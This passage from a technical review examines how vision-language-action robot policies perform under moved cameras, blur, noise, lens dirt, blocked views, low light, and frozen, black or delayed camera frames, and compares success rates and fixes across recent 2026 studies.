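*W* stays frozen, and *A* and *B* are narrow matrices whose product is the correction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, *W* has a million entries, while *A* and *B* together have 32,000 if their width, or rank, is 16. This is LoRA, a widely used fine-tuning method, applied only to the vision encoder. FLA trains 4.7 million parameters in total.

On LIBERO tasks seen from new viewpoints, π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of rollouts without adaptation, 87.1% with FTM, and 90.8% with FLA. Applying LoRA across the whole model reached 90.3% with 467 million trainable parameters. FLA's success rate fell from 94.6% for small camera shifts to 87.9% for large ones. The version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues trained on many camera positions scored 92.8% on LIBERO-Plus but 65.2% on the new viewpoints.

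FTM works even though it treats every patch alike and so can't move the mug's features from one patch to another. A fixed change of camera requires only a fixed change in how the policy converts images to movements, and the later layers may be able to produce that change from the altered features. If so, FTM's success doesn't prove that the features were the original fault, because changing the features can also compensate for a conversion that no longer fits the camera's position.

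The new demonstrations also contain the right movements for the tasks in the test, which the unadapted policy didn't receive. A fairer baseline would have had one extra demonstration per task from the old camera. But the extra data can't explain everything. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried prompt learning, which trains a few additional input tokens instead. It averaged 75.1% across changes in camera, lighting, texture and image quality, lower than the 83.6% of π0.5 with no adaptation.

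The supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* offers a theoretical justification based on three assumptions:

- A small change in the features causes only a small change in the policy's actions. Formally, if *g*(*z*) is the distribution of actions for features *z*, then *d*(*g*(*z*), *g*(*z*′)) ≤ *L*‖*z* − *z*′‖ for some constant *L*. The distance *d* is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of actions.
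- The right actions are the same before and after the camera moves.
- A simple correction of the FTM or FLA type can approximately map the new features back to the old ones.

The first assumption implies that the actions change by at most *L* times the average distance between the new features and a reference point *z*\*, the average of the old features. If an FTM correction brings the features to within a root-mean-square distance *ε* of *z*\*, the change is at most *Lε*. For FLA, the supplement uses the standard result that the best correction of rank *r* differs from the ideal correction by a squared error of *σ*²ᵣ₊₁ + *σ*²ᵣ₊₂ + …, where *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ … are the ideal correction's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions. This error is small if a few directions dominate.

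The bounds are correct but are a poor guide to whether the robot will succeed. With *γ* = −1 and *β* = *z*\*, FTM would replace every image's features with the same average features. Then *ε* would be zero and the bound would be perfect, but the policy would get no visual information about the scene. A useful theorem would compare each new image with the old camera's image of the same scene. The third assumption also presupposes much of what the theory is supposed to explain.

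As evidence for this, the supplement plots the features in two dimensions. Before adaptation, features from the new camera form a separate cluster, and after FLA they lie next to those from the old camera. t-SNE, the plotting method, doesn't reliably preserve distances between clusters, so the experiments are better evidence.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also adapted π0.5 to a new viewpoint on a real Franka arm, using one demonstration for each of five tasks, including stacking blocks and opening a drawer. They report consistent success on all five but give no rate for each task. With imperfect demonstrations, which included awkward grasps and slight delays, they put FLA's success rate at 90.7%. The main drawback is that a correction trained for one camera position may not suit the next, so if the camera moves again, someone may have to repeat the demonstration for every task.

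## Noise, blur, dirt on the lens and blocked views

Noise, blur, dirt on the lens and blocked views remove different kinds of information from an image, so how bad the image looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how well a policy will perform with it.

### What each fault removes

Grainy noise has two main sources. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a pixel collects *N* of them on average, the actual number varies by about √*N* from picture to picture. The electronics add a random error of their own, with a standard deviation of *r*. The ratio of signal to noise is then

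*N* / √(*N* + *r*²)

With *r* = 5, a pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, so the noise is 1% of the signal. In a dim scene with 100 photons per pixel, the noise is 11% of the signal.

A longer exposure collects more light but adds motion blur. The blur's length is the exposure time multiplied by the speed at which the scene moves across the image. Suppose a wrist camera's picture is 346 pixels wide and covers 48 centimetres of table. If the arm moves at 10 centimetres per second, the table crosses the image at about 72 pixels per second. A 10-millisecond exposure blurs it by less than a pixel, and a 300-millisecond exposure by about 22 pixels.

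Defocus occurs when an object is too near or too far for the lens setting, and it spreads each point of the object over a small disc. All blur removes fine detail first. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of *σ* pixels reduces the contrast of stripes that repeat every *p* pixels to a share of

exp(−2π²*σ*²/*p*²)

After a Gaussian blur with *σ* = 3 pixels, stripes 30 pixels apart keep 82% of their contrast, while stripes 6 pixels apart keep less than 1%. The mug is still visible as a soft blob, but its handle is lost.

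Dead pixels and black lines from electrical interference erase parts of the image and leave the rest unchanged, but they also add hard edges that aren't in the scene. A drop of water or a smear of oil on the lens blurs whatever is behind it. Lossy compression removes mostly fine detail and, at extreme settings, adds visible blocks or false textures.

Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, distinguish faults such as blur and dirt on the lens from objects that block the view. If a box hides a mug, a camera half a metre to the side may still have a clear view of it. A drop on the lens moves with the camera, so they argue that moving the camera doesn't help. This is a little too strong, because a small drop covers a different part of the scene when the camera turns. Turning the camera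 doesn't help if blur or grease affects the whole lens, but a second camera with a clean lens may help in either case.

### Blur and fog in simulation

The "sensor noise" tasks in LIBERO-Plus use three kinds of blur, which are motion blur, Gaussian blur and zoom blur. The strongest Gaussian blur has a standard deviation of 10 pixels. If an image 224 pixels wide shows a metre of table, 10 pixels cover about 4.5 centimetres, or about half the width of a mug.

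In the final benchmark of Fei and colleagues, π0 scored 79.0% on these tasks, OpenVLA-OFT 75.8% and π0-FAST 74.4%. UniVLA scored 21.2%, OpenVLA 15.2%, NORA 12.8% and WorldVLA 10.9%. Part of the gap comes from the wrist camera, since OpenVLA-OFT drops to 49.9% without one. That is still more than three times the score of OpenVLA, which has the same pair of vision encoders and also sees only the third-person view, so the choice of encoder alone doesn't determine how well a policy copes with blur.

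Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, ran a broader test on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. They applied up to 19 corruptions, including real pixel noise, at the three strongest of five levels. Four of the policies succeed in about 96% of rollouts with clean images. At the strongest level, averaged over all corruptions, their own policy, StableVLA, succeeded in 67% of rollouts, π0.5 in 63%, OpenVLA-OFT in 59% and VLA-Adapter in 40%. StableVLA and VLA-Adapter each have half a billion parameters and differ mainly in the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model, so that network seems to have a large effect on robustness.

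Results differ widely between faults, which the averages don't show. The table gives StableVLA's success rates in percent at the strongest level for three of the four LIBERO task groups.

| Fault | Varied positions | Varied objects | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 98.8 | 93.6 |
| JPEG compression | 94.4 | 97.4 | 73.8 |
| Pixelation | 94.4 | 95.6 | 84.6 |
| Fog | 94.4 | 94.8 | 57.0 |
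| Gaussian noise | 74.0 | 64.8 | 25.0 |
| Motion blur | 82.6 | 27.4 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 49.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The levels have no common scale, so the table can't show that blur is inherently worse than fog. It does show that a fault can barely affect a policy in one group of tasks and make it fail almost completely in another. The contrast is sharper for VLA-Adapter, which in the thickest fog completed 93.6% of the tasks with varied positions and 0.2% of those with varied objects. StableVLA completed 94.8% of the varied-object tasks in the same fog, so the objects were still recognisable.

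Success rates can also drop sharply over a narrow range of noise strengths. On the tasks with varied objects, VLA-Adapter's success rate was 97.2% at the lowest of the three Gaussian noise levels, 53.8% at the middle level and 0.0% at the highest. Testing at only one level could make this policy look either robust to noise or unable to handle it.

### Noise, lines and drops

Before trying to repair the images, Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues tested two policies with five faults: noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 (a fifth of the brightness range), a black square in the centre, black lines over 20% of the image, black lines over 50% of it, and blurry, semi-transparent drops. They ran the tests in simulation, on LIBERO's long tasks and on Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

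| Fault | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 43 | 58 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 13 | 27.6 |
| Black central square | 65 | 16 | 33 |
| Lines over 20% | 62 | 1 | 20 |
| Lines over 50% | 2 | 0 | 20.6 |
| Water drops | 68 | 11 | 40 |

The noise alters every pixel but hardly affected π0.5, and the 3-point loss may well be chance. Errors independent from pixel to pixel largely cancel out when averaged. Over a patch of 14 × 14 pixels, averaging reduces noise of 0.20 to 0.20/√196, or about 0.014. A network can learn features that do something similar, though it doesn't simply average its patches.

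The lines leave half of the rows intact, and a person would still recognise everything on the table, but π0.5 fails almost every time. This is probably less because information is missing than because hard horizontal edges in nearly every patch produce features unlike any in the training data. When Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues filled in the lines with a restoration network before the policy received the image, success returned to 87%, although that network had learned from the same tasks. Isolated dead pixels may also produce unfamiliar features, which would fit π0's low score with them in the evaluation by Guo and colleagues.

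Noise that barely affects π0.5 cuts SmolVLA's success rate on LIBERO by more than two-thirds. On Meta-World, SmolVLA does about as badly with lines over 20% of the image as with lines over 50%.

### Oil, plastic and noise on a real robot

Fu and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real two-armed robot with a head camera and two wrist cameras. They smeared oil on the lens, covered it with plastic, and added noise or defocus blur to the images in software. Across four tasks, including pouring water and packing a doll into a box, π0.5 succeeded in an average of 82.5% of trials with clean images. Its average success rate fell to 62.5% with oil, 57% with blur, 52.5% with the plastic cover, and 21% with noise.

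Noise was the worst fault here but the mildest for π0.5 in simulation, even though its strength was similar. The standard settings for the three levels Fu and colleagues used are standard deviations of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.26. Resolution may explain some of the difference. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues added noise to images 360 pixels wide, and if these are then shrunk to 224 pixels by averaging, more than a third of the noise is removed. The real tasks may also demand more precision. Each result for oil or plastic comes from only ten trials per task, but a 62-point loss from noise, measured at three levels, is too large to be chance. The strength of the noise alone therefore doesn't predict how far a policy's success rate will fall.

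### Compressed images

The few studies that test compression directly in robot control suggest that ordinary settings do little harm. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models*, placed various compressors between a simulator and unmodified policies. JPEG reduced the images from 24 bits per pixel for raw colour to about 1.1. With these images, π0.5 succeeded in 38.7% of rollouts on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 41% in what appears to be the same set-up without compression.

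The SPARC compressor reached 57.2% with a twentieth of JPEG's data. A compressed image can't contain more information about the scene than the original, so the improvement over uncompressed images must come from training. SPARC's decoder, which rebuilds the image, was trained to bring the policy's actions closer to the demonstrations, so it produces images that suit this policy. The result therefore isn't evidence that compression helps.

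Extreme compression causes failures. When the data rate fell from 0.053 to 0.015 bits per pixel, the success rate with the SPARC compressor dropped from 57.2% to 14.4%. On LIBERO-Plus, both SPARC and a general-purpose neural compressor came close to the uncompressed success rate at 0.03 to 0.05 bits per pixel for most kinds of perturbation. By comparison, JPEG at the default quality of ROS 2, a widely used robot software system, takes about 1.9 bits per pixel on camera images from a real robot. Too little compression also causes problems on a slow link, because the frames arrive late.

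Evidence from real video supports this. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) found that only mild damage from streaming compression remains once software has shrunk the frames for π0.5. *V-CAGE* (2026) compressed the training videos instead. π0.5 performed about equally well on four tasks whether it was trained on heavily compressed or raw recordings, with differences of 4 points or less. This result is useful for storing data, but the experiment doesn't test a policy that first receives compressed images in operation.

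### Blocked views

When a view is partly blocked, which part of the image is hidden matters more than how much is hidden. Kim and colleagues ranked image regions by how much data SPARC allocated to them. The gripper and the target object tended to rank high. Covering the top 30% of the area in uncompressed images cut the success rate from 41% to 2%, and covering the top 10% roughly halved it. Covering a random 30% reduced it only to about 35%.

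*LIBERO-Occ* (2026) introduces a simulated benchmark in which objects block the camera's view, with several types and severities of obstruction. It also proposes a model that generates a view from another position and passes it to the policy along with the real image. This avoids the cost of another camera, but if an object is completely hidden, its position in the generated view is a guess.

A movable camera can collect the missing information instead. *Recovering the View* (2026) describes A-FAR, a policy that controls one arm holding a camera and another that does the task. In the paper's real-world trials with blocked views, A-FAR averaged 73.3% success across pressing a button, picking up a pepper and cleaning a rack. The best of three comparison policies, which included π0.5, reached 43.3%. The difference is sizeable but uncertain, because each task had only ten trials, giving 22 successes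 out of 30 for A-FAR and 13 for the comparison policy.

*EgoReveal* (2026) divides such a task into two stages. The camera arm first moves sideways until it has a clear view of a partly hidden object, and then the other arm picks the object up. The paper scores the stages separately, which distinguishes a robot that never found a clear view from one that saw the object and missed the grasp. Both systems need some cue about which way to look. In *EgoReveal*, the cue is the part of the object that is always visible at the start.

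### Event cameras for dark and blurred scenes

In a dark room, an ordinary camera takes pictures that are noisy, blurred or black, depending on its settings. An event camera avoids this trade-off because it has no exposure time. Each of its pixels works independently and sends a signal, called an event, when its brightness changes enough. The event records the pixel's position, the time, and whether the brightness rose or fell.

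Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026) added event data to SmolVLA in *E-VLA*. They fitted a low-cost arm with a wrist camera that records both images and events, and collected 724 demonstrations at light levels from 200 down to 40 lux. For each decision, the system uses the latest 2,000 events instead of those from a fixed period, because the arm produces more events when it moves faster.

They tried two ways of combining events with images. The simpler one paints the events over the image, in colours that show whether each pixel became brighter or darker, and adds no parameters. The other, an adapter, makes a second image from the number of events at each pixel. A small network processes this image and merges its features with those of the ordinary image at four points inside the vision encoder. This adds 13 million parameters, less than 3% of the model. During training, they randomly blanked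 half of the ordinary images so that the policy would learn to use the events.

The table gives scores in percent for picking up an object and putting it in a cup. Grasping and placing each earn half the credit at each of ten test positions, so a single grasp or placement adds 5 points.

| Light (lux) | Images only | Painted events | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
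| 35 | 70 | 85 | 95 |
| 30 | 35 | 75 | 90 |
| 25 | 0 | 65 | 90 |
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 90 |

The adapter still scored 80% at 4 lux, but sensor noise cut that to 35% at 2 lux. The larger π0.5 model also scored zero at 20 lux with images alone and 90% with the adapter, so a larger model doesn't make up for the lack of event data. Software that brightened the images reached at most 10% at 20 lux because it can't recover detail from pixels the sensor recorded as black.

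These light levels apply to one camera whose images were unusually dark. Zhai and colleagues fixed its exposure at 10 milliseconds, and its gain was low, so even at 200 lux the average grey value was only about 60 out of 255. The policies in Cowling's study showed no clear loss at 45 lux because automatic exposure kept their images bright. The high scores also depend partly on training with demonstrations recorded in low light. After training only at 200 lux, the policy with the adapter scored 45% at 20 lux, and the policy with painted events scored 10%.

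Zhai and colleagues tested blur by lengthening the exposure. With images alone, the policy scored 100% at 100 milliseconds, 40% at 300 and zero at 1,000. With the adapter, it scored 85% at 300 milliseconds and 25% at 1,000. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second can't expose each one for more than 33 milliseconds, so this arm would rarely produce such blur in normal use. But an arm moving ten times as fast would blur a 30-millisecond exposure as much as this one blurs a 300-millisecond exposure.

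Events carry little information about colour. When the robot had to sort objects by colour, the adapter's score fell from 97.5% at 75 lux to 70% at 20 lux, mainly because the robot put objects in the wrong cup. Events also don't show what is behind an obstacle. In a stacking task, the cube in the gripper blocked the wrist camera's view, and the adapter scored only 60% even at 75 lux. Finally, events occur only when brightness changes. A wrist camera produces these changes as it moves over the table, but a fixed event camera would record almost nothing from a motionless mug in steady light.

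A second system gave similar results on a more capable arm. In *Event-VLA* (2026), a Franka robot attempted four tasks ten times each in each of three lighting conditions. In near-darkness, the policy using event data succeeded in 52.5% of trials, compared with 15% for π0. In normal light, the two were about equal, at 72.5% for the policy using event data and 75% for π0.

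## Missing, frozen and late camera frames

Some camera faults affect whether and when images arrive. If a camera loses power or a hand covers its lens, the policy may receive a black image. If the video stream hangs, the software may keep supplying the last picture it received, so the image freezes. A busy connection can drop single frames. Every frame can also arrive late because the network is slow or the policy takes a long time to compute its actions.

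One dropped frame usually does little harm. A policy that replans twice a second uses only one in every 15 frames from a camera that delivers 30 a second. If that frame is missing, the policy can use the previous one, which is 33 milliseconds older. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels about 8 millimetres in that time.

A black image contains no information about the scene, while a frozen image looks like an ordinary training image and falsely indicates that nothing has moved. Suppose the image freezes when the gripper is 20 centimetres to the right of a mug. The policy moves the arm left, which is correct at first. Once the arm has covered the 20 centimetres, the image still shows the gap, so the policy may keep moving the arm left.

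### One camera black or frozen

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two faults in *Blackout vs. Freeze*. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with and without proprioception (here, the gripper's position, its orientation and how far its fingers are open). They then tested them on three of the four LIBERO task groups while either the third-person or the wrist camera failed. A blackout set every pixel to zero, and a freeze repeated the frame from the moment the fault began while the simulation continued. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 450 rollouts, for faults that lasted the whole rollout.

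| Policy | No fault | Third-person black | Third-person frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 without proprioception | 94.4 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T without proprioception | 97.1 | 34.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The harm from a frozen image builds up over time. With a frozen wrist camera, both policies moved the arm during the first second in almost the same direction as with working cameras. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, the direction with the frozen camera was practically unrelated to the direction with working cameras.

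Suh and colleagues also recorded whether the robot displaced an object other than the target by more than 2 centimetres, whether the contact force stayed above 100 newtons for at least five steps (a quarter of a second), and whether any joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit. The next table gives the percentage of rollouts in which each event occurred, for π0.5 with proprioception on the tasks that vary the objects' positions.

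| Fault | Success | Other object displaced | Sustained high force | Joint too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Third-person black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Third-person frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

The robot touched objects other than the target in 19.5% of time steps when the wrist camera's image was frozen, compared with 1.4% when the image was black.

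Successful rollouts end early, which leaves less time for accidents and could exaggerate the difference. GR00T without proprioception gives a fairer comparison because it failed all of these tasks with either wrist-camera fault, so every rollout ran to the time limit. A joint still went too fast in 90.0% of rollouts with the frozen camera and 18.0% with the black one, and sustained high force occurred in 33.3% and 0.0%, respectively. A benchmark that measured only success would miss this difference.

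In other rollouts, the fault began shortly after the gripper closed. π0.5 with proprioception then succeeded in 77.3% of rollouts when the wrist camera went black and 69.3% when it froze. Its success rate was 66.0% when the third-person camera went black but still fell to 6.7% when that camera froze, probably because the image kept showing the gripper where it had grasped the object.

A black wrist camera was clearly worse than a frozen one for only one hazard, dropped objects. Without proprioception, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of rollouts and GR00T in 42.7% when the wrist image was black, compared with 6.7% for both when it froze. An image frozen just after the grasp correctly shows closed fingers, while a black image shows no fingers. With proprioception, the drop rates were between 2.0% and 6.7%, and the differences between the two wrist faults could be due to chance.

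On a real WidowX arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten trials with working cameras, in nine with the third-person camera black, and in five with it frozen. It failed every trial when the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with the third-person camera black, the robot touched something it shouldn't have. Frozen images consistently brought the arm closer to its joint limits in simulation, but not on the real robot. The real arm's controller capped the size of each step and the joint positions, which may have hidden the effect.

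### What proprioception can replace

Proprioception can partly replace a camera's view of the robot, but not of the objects. Suh and colleagues made parts of the simulated scene invisible to one camera, without changing the physics, to find out which missing information matters. When they hid the arm and the gripper's palm from the third-person camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of rollouts without proprioception and 63.3% with it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, it succeeded in 2.7% of rollouts with or without proprioception.

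Proprioception helps much less with a frozen image, because the two inputs then contradict each other. With a frozen wrist camera, π0.5 displaced other objects slightly more often with proprioception (42.7%) than without it (37.3%). With the third-person camera black, forcing the network to give proprioception progressively more weight reduced π0.5's success rate from 24.7% to zero.

Training with black images worked better. Suh and colleagues blacked out the third-person camera in 20% of π0.5's training samples, which raised its success rate from 22.0% to 94.0% with that camera black and from 2.7% to 53.0% with it frozen. Doing the same for the wrist camera raised the success rate from 20.7% to 73.3% with that camera black and from zero to 30.0% with it frozen. But a robot's owner can't know in advance which camera will fail. When training covered both cameras, with each black in 10% of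 samples, π0.5 still did well with black images but scored only 12.7% and 8.7% with frozen ones.

One repair that needs no retraining replaces an image's features with the average features from normal images if the image is completely black or exactly matches the previous one. This raised π0.5's success rate with a frozen third-person camera from 6.0% to 68.0%. With the camera black, the rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the robot displaced other objects twice as often (13.3% of rollouts instead of 6.7%). When the wrist camera went black around the time of the grasp, the repair lowered the success rate from 76.7% to 50.7%. It would also fail to detect a delayed stream, because the frames keep changing.

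### All cameras lost for a moment

Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) studied short interruptions of all cameras at once in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*. Their robot has two arms and three cameras, one on the head and one on each hand. The policy receives images, the instruction and the motor currents, which indicate how hard the joints are working, but no joint angles.

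Their training method, TMD, starts from the network's attention weights, which determine how much each input contributes to the output. At each training step, the software adds up the weights for images, instruction and motor currents. In the next step, it blanks whichever input had the largest share in a random selection of samples, up to 60% of them. The training loss also contains a term that favours balance:

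*L* = *L*_task − *λH*, with *H* = −Σ *p*ₘ log *p*ₘ

Here *p*ₘ is the share of input *m*, and *λ* is 0.001. *H* is largest when the three inputs have equal shares. After training, images had 37%, motor currents 34% and the instruction 29%.

In the test, each action chunk had a 10% chance of being computed without any images, so a trial that needs 20 chunks would have an 88% chance of including at least one such chunk. The table gives successes out of five trials.

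| Task | Ordinary training, no fault | Ordinary training, images lost | TMD, no fault | TMD, images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total (of 30) | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 |

The difference between 2 and 15 successes is too large to be due to chance, although the results for single tasks are not reliable. TMD's total stayed the same partly because its successes on the plug task rose by luck and it had none to lose on the zipper task. Chunks computed without images also made the commands jump. With ordinary training, the command changed about 3.1 times as much when such a chunk arrived as when other chunks did, and with TMD it changed 2.3 times as much.

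The test used the same fault that TMD was trained on, blanked image features. A real camera that goes black still produces features, and Shikada and colleagues didn't test that or a lasting loss. They also trained a version with inputs blanked at random, which succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials with all images present. But that version also lacked the balancing term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of choosing the dominant input over a random one.

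It's also uncertain whether TMD's robustness comes from balanced attention. Suh and colleagues adjusted an ordinary π0.5 to match the attention shares of the version trained with black images. With the third-person camera black, the adjustment raised success only from 22.0% to 26.7%, while the version trained with black images reached 94.7%.

### Chunk length and reaction time

Even with perfect cameras, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second through a half-second action chunk travels 12.5 centimetres before a new image can affect its motion. If someone pushes aside the mug it is reaching for just after the camera takes an image, the gripper may arrive at the mug's old position before the policy can respond.

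Computing time adds to the delay. Let *E* be the time the robot spends executing each chunk and *L* the time from taking a picture to having a new chunk. A robot that stands still while the policy computes takes up to *E* + 2*L* to react, because a change just after one picture doesn't appear until the next. A robot that keeps moving takes up to *E* + *L*. If *E* is 0.5 seconds and *L* is 0.1 seconds, the maximum delays are 0.7 and 0.6 seconds. At 25 centimetres per second, the robot that keeps moving travels up to 15 centimetres before it reacts, while the one that pauses travels up to 12.5 even though it reacts later.

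Replanning every 0.1 seconds would cut the moving robot's reaction time to 0.2 seconds and the distance to 5 centimetres. But consecutive chunks may follow different strategies, as Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) explain in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. If one chunk moves the arm above an obstacle and the next moves it below, the arm jerks when it switches, and frequent replanning creates more of these switches.

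More frequent camera feedback doesn't always help, even when the scene changes during the task. When *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changed the scene mid-task, X-VLA succeeded in 10.8% of rollouts when it executed two actions per image and 39.2% when it executed 16. π0.5 also succeeded slightly more often with four actions per image (64.1%) than with two (61.1%).

### Late images

If an image is late, the policy plans from a position the arm has already left, so the new chunk repeats movement the arm has made. *Homeward* (2026) reports that unmodified policies scored 15 to 48 percentage points lower when images and joint readings were a quarter of a second old. If the robot holds still for that quarter of a second, the plan still matches the arm's position when the arm starts to move. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) leaves delayed commands out of its robustness score because waiting for the arm to settle and then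 replanning removes the problem in nearly motionless scenes.

Waiting doesn't help if the object is moving. In *Reflex* (2026), a simulated humanoid caught 88.4% of thrown objects without added camera delay, 83.0% with 40 milliseconds of delay and 72.7% with 60.

Delayed images from one camera can be just as damaging. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) delayed, froze or replayed the images of one camera while the other stayed current. Averaged over these faults, π0.5's success rate fell from 97.2% to 21.4% when the third-person camera was affected and to 19.7% when the wrist camera was. On a real Franka arm, delaying the third-person images by one planning cycle reduced π0.5's successes on a pick-and-place task from ten out of ten trials to two. With the same delay, it still completed all ten trials of a shorter task, moving a box sideways.

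Most of the damage comes from delays the policy was not trained on. Lazzati and colleagues' delayed policies did well on LIBERO because they had learned to act on old images. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested policies without such training on images 1 to 10 steps old, which is at most half a second at LIBERO's usual 20 steps per second. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 12%, and UniVLA's from 95% to 36%.

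Peng and colleagues then trained a policy on pairs of current and older images, with the currently correct action as the target for both. On the tasks that vary the object, it succeeded in 80.6% of rollouts with delayed images alone, compared with 3.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Their full system adds a small network on the robot that receives current images, while the large model runs on a remote server. This system averaged 73% success over all LIBERO tasks with delays of up to 40 steps. On a real arm with one second of added network delay, it succeeded in eight of ten trials with a stationary target and seven of ten with a moving one.

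Training on old images has helped much less when a camera freezes. Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 further with images up to 40 frames old in about 6% of samples. Its success rate rose from zero to 7.3% with a frozen third-person camera but stayed at zero with a frozen wrist camera. The two studies differed in how much they trained on old images, but a frozen image also keeps getting older, so no fixed correction can fit it.

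Some systems use older images on purpose. The humanoid in *VLK* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the sharpest frame from the last 0.3 seconds to avoid motion blur. A hand moving at 0.25 metres per second could have moved up to 7.5 centimetres since that frame was taken.

### Computing the next chunk while moving

A robot can avoid pauses if the policy computes the next chunk while the current one is still running. If computing takes time *δ* and each action lasts Δ*t*, the first

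*d* = ⌊*δ*/Δ*t*⌋

actions of the new chunk are out of date when it arrives. The brackets mean rounding down. At 50 actions a second, *d* is 1 for π0 on a good consumer graphics card and 13 on a slow cloud connection, according to Agouzoul (2026) in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*.

Black, Galliker and Levine's real-time chunking fixes those *d* actions to the ones the robot is about to execute anyway. The action head then fills in the rest so that the movement continues smoothly, giving the old plan less and less weight for later actions. They tested it with π0.5 on a real two-armed robot, on tasks such as lighting a candle with a match. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay didn't slow the robot with real-time chunking, but made it steadily slower when it paused between chunks. At these delays, averaging the old and new chunks made the arms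 oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

Smoothing the transition between action chunks doesn't make the camera image newer. Agouzoul compared four methods on LIBERO using SmolVLA. With a delay of 20 steps, the success rate of real-time chunking fell from about 75% to 20%, not far above the 10% to 12% for switching directly to each new chunk. *VLASH* (2025) instead gives the policy the joint readings expected when the new chunk starts. Its success rate was about 55%, but the test supplied the true future readings, which a real robot wouldn't have.

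A2C2 performed best at long delays, still scoring about 58%. It adds a small network that corrects every action using the newest image. The images in this test were always current, so the result applies to delays caused by slow computing. If the camera stream is late or frozen, the correcting network receives the same outdated image as the policy.

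## Wrist cameras, several views and 3D input

A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its position relative to the gripper stays the same wherever the arm goes. If *p* is a mug's position in the wrist camera's coordinates, its position relative to the gripper is

*g* = *R*ₘ*p* + *τ*ₘ

where *R*ₘ and *τ*ₘ describe the camera's mount and stay constant until someone changes it. A policy can therefore learn a rule such as "if the mug is left of centre, move left". The rule still holds after someone bumps the tripod of the third-person camera.

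The wrist camera also sees objects at close range. If its picture is 224 pixels wide and spans 20 centimetres of table, each pixel covers about 0.9 millimetres, compared with 4.5 millimetres in a third-person picture of the same resolution that spans a metre. An 8-centimetre mug is then about 90 pixels wide instead of 18, so a 10-pixel blur covers about a ninth of its width instead of about half. However, the wrist camera's view is narrow and may miss the mug at the start of a reach, and a held object can block the view.

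### OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT both with and without its wrist camera. The table gives success rates in percent from their first analysis.

| Change | With wrist camera | Without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Moved third-person camera | 59.7 | 16.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 |
| Image quality | 76.7 | 51.4 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 |
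| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 43.7 |

The largest gain, 43 points, comes with a moved camera. LIBERO-Plus moves only the third-person camera, so the wrist camera still delivers the view the policy was trained on. OpenVLA-OFT may be relying on the wrist camera in many of the tasks it completes, so its score of 59.7% may overstate how often it can interpret an unfamiliar viewpoint.

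The wrist camera seems to be a disadvantage when the arm starts from a new pose. The final benchmark shows the same pattern, with 31.9% with the wrist camera and 38.7% without it. This may be because a new starting pose changes almost everything the wrist camera sees but leaves most of the third-person image the same.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Fei and colleagues trained the version without a wrist camera themselves but used the developers' released model for the version with one. The benchmark's software adds some uncertainty too. *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released LIBERO-Plus evaluator appends the perturbation's settings to most instructions, so most variants change the text as well as the scene. Correcting the instructions left one policy's total unchanged at 86.2% and raised another's from 51.5% to 70.8%. A fault of that size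 could shift individual scores in the table, but it is unlikely to explain a 43-point gap between two versions of the same policy.

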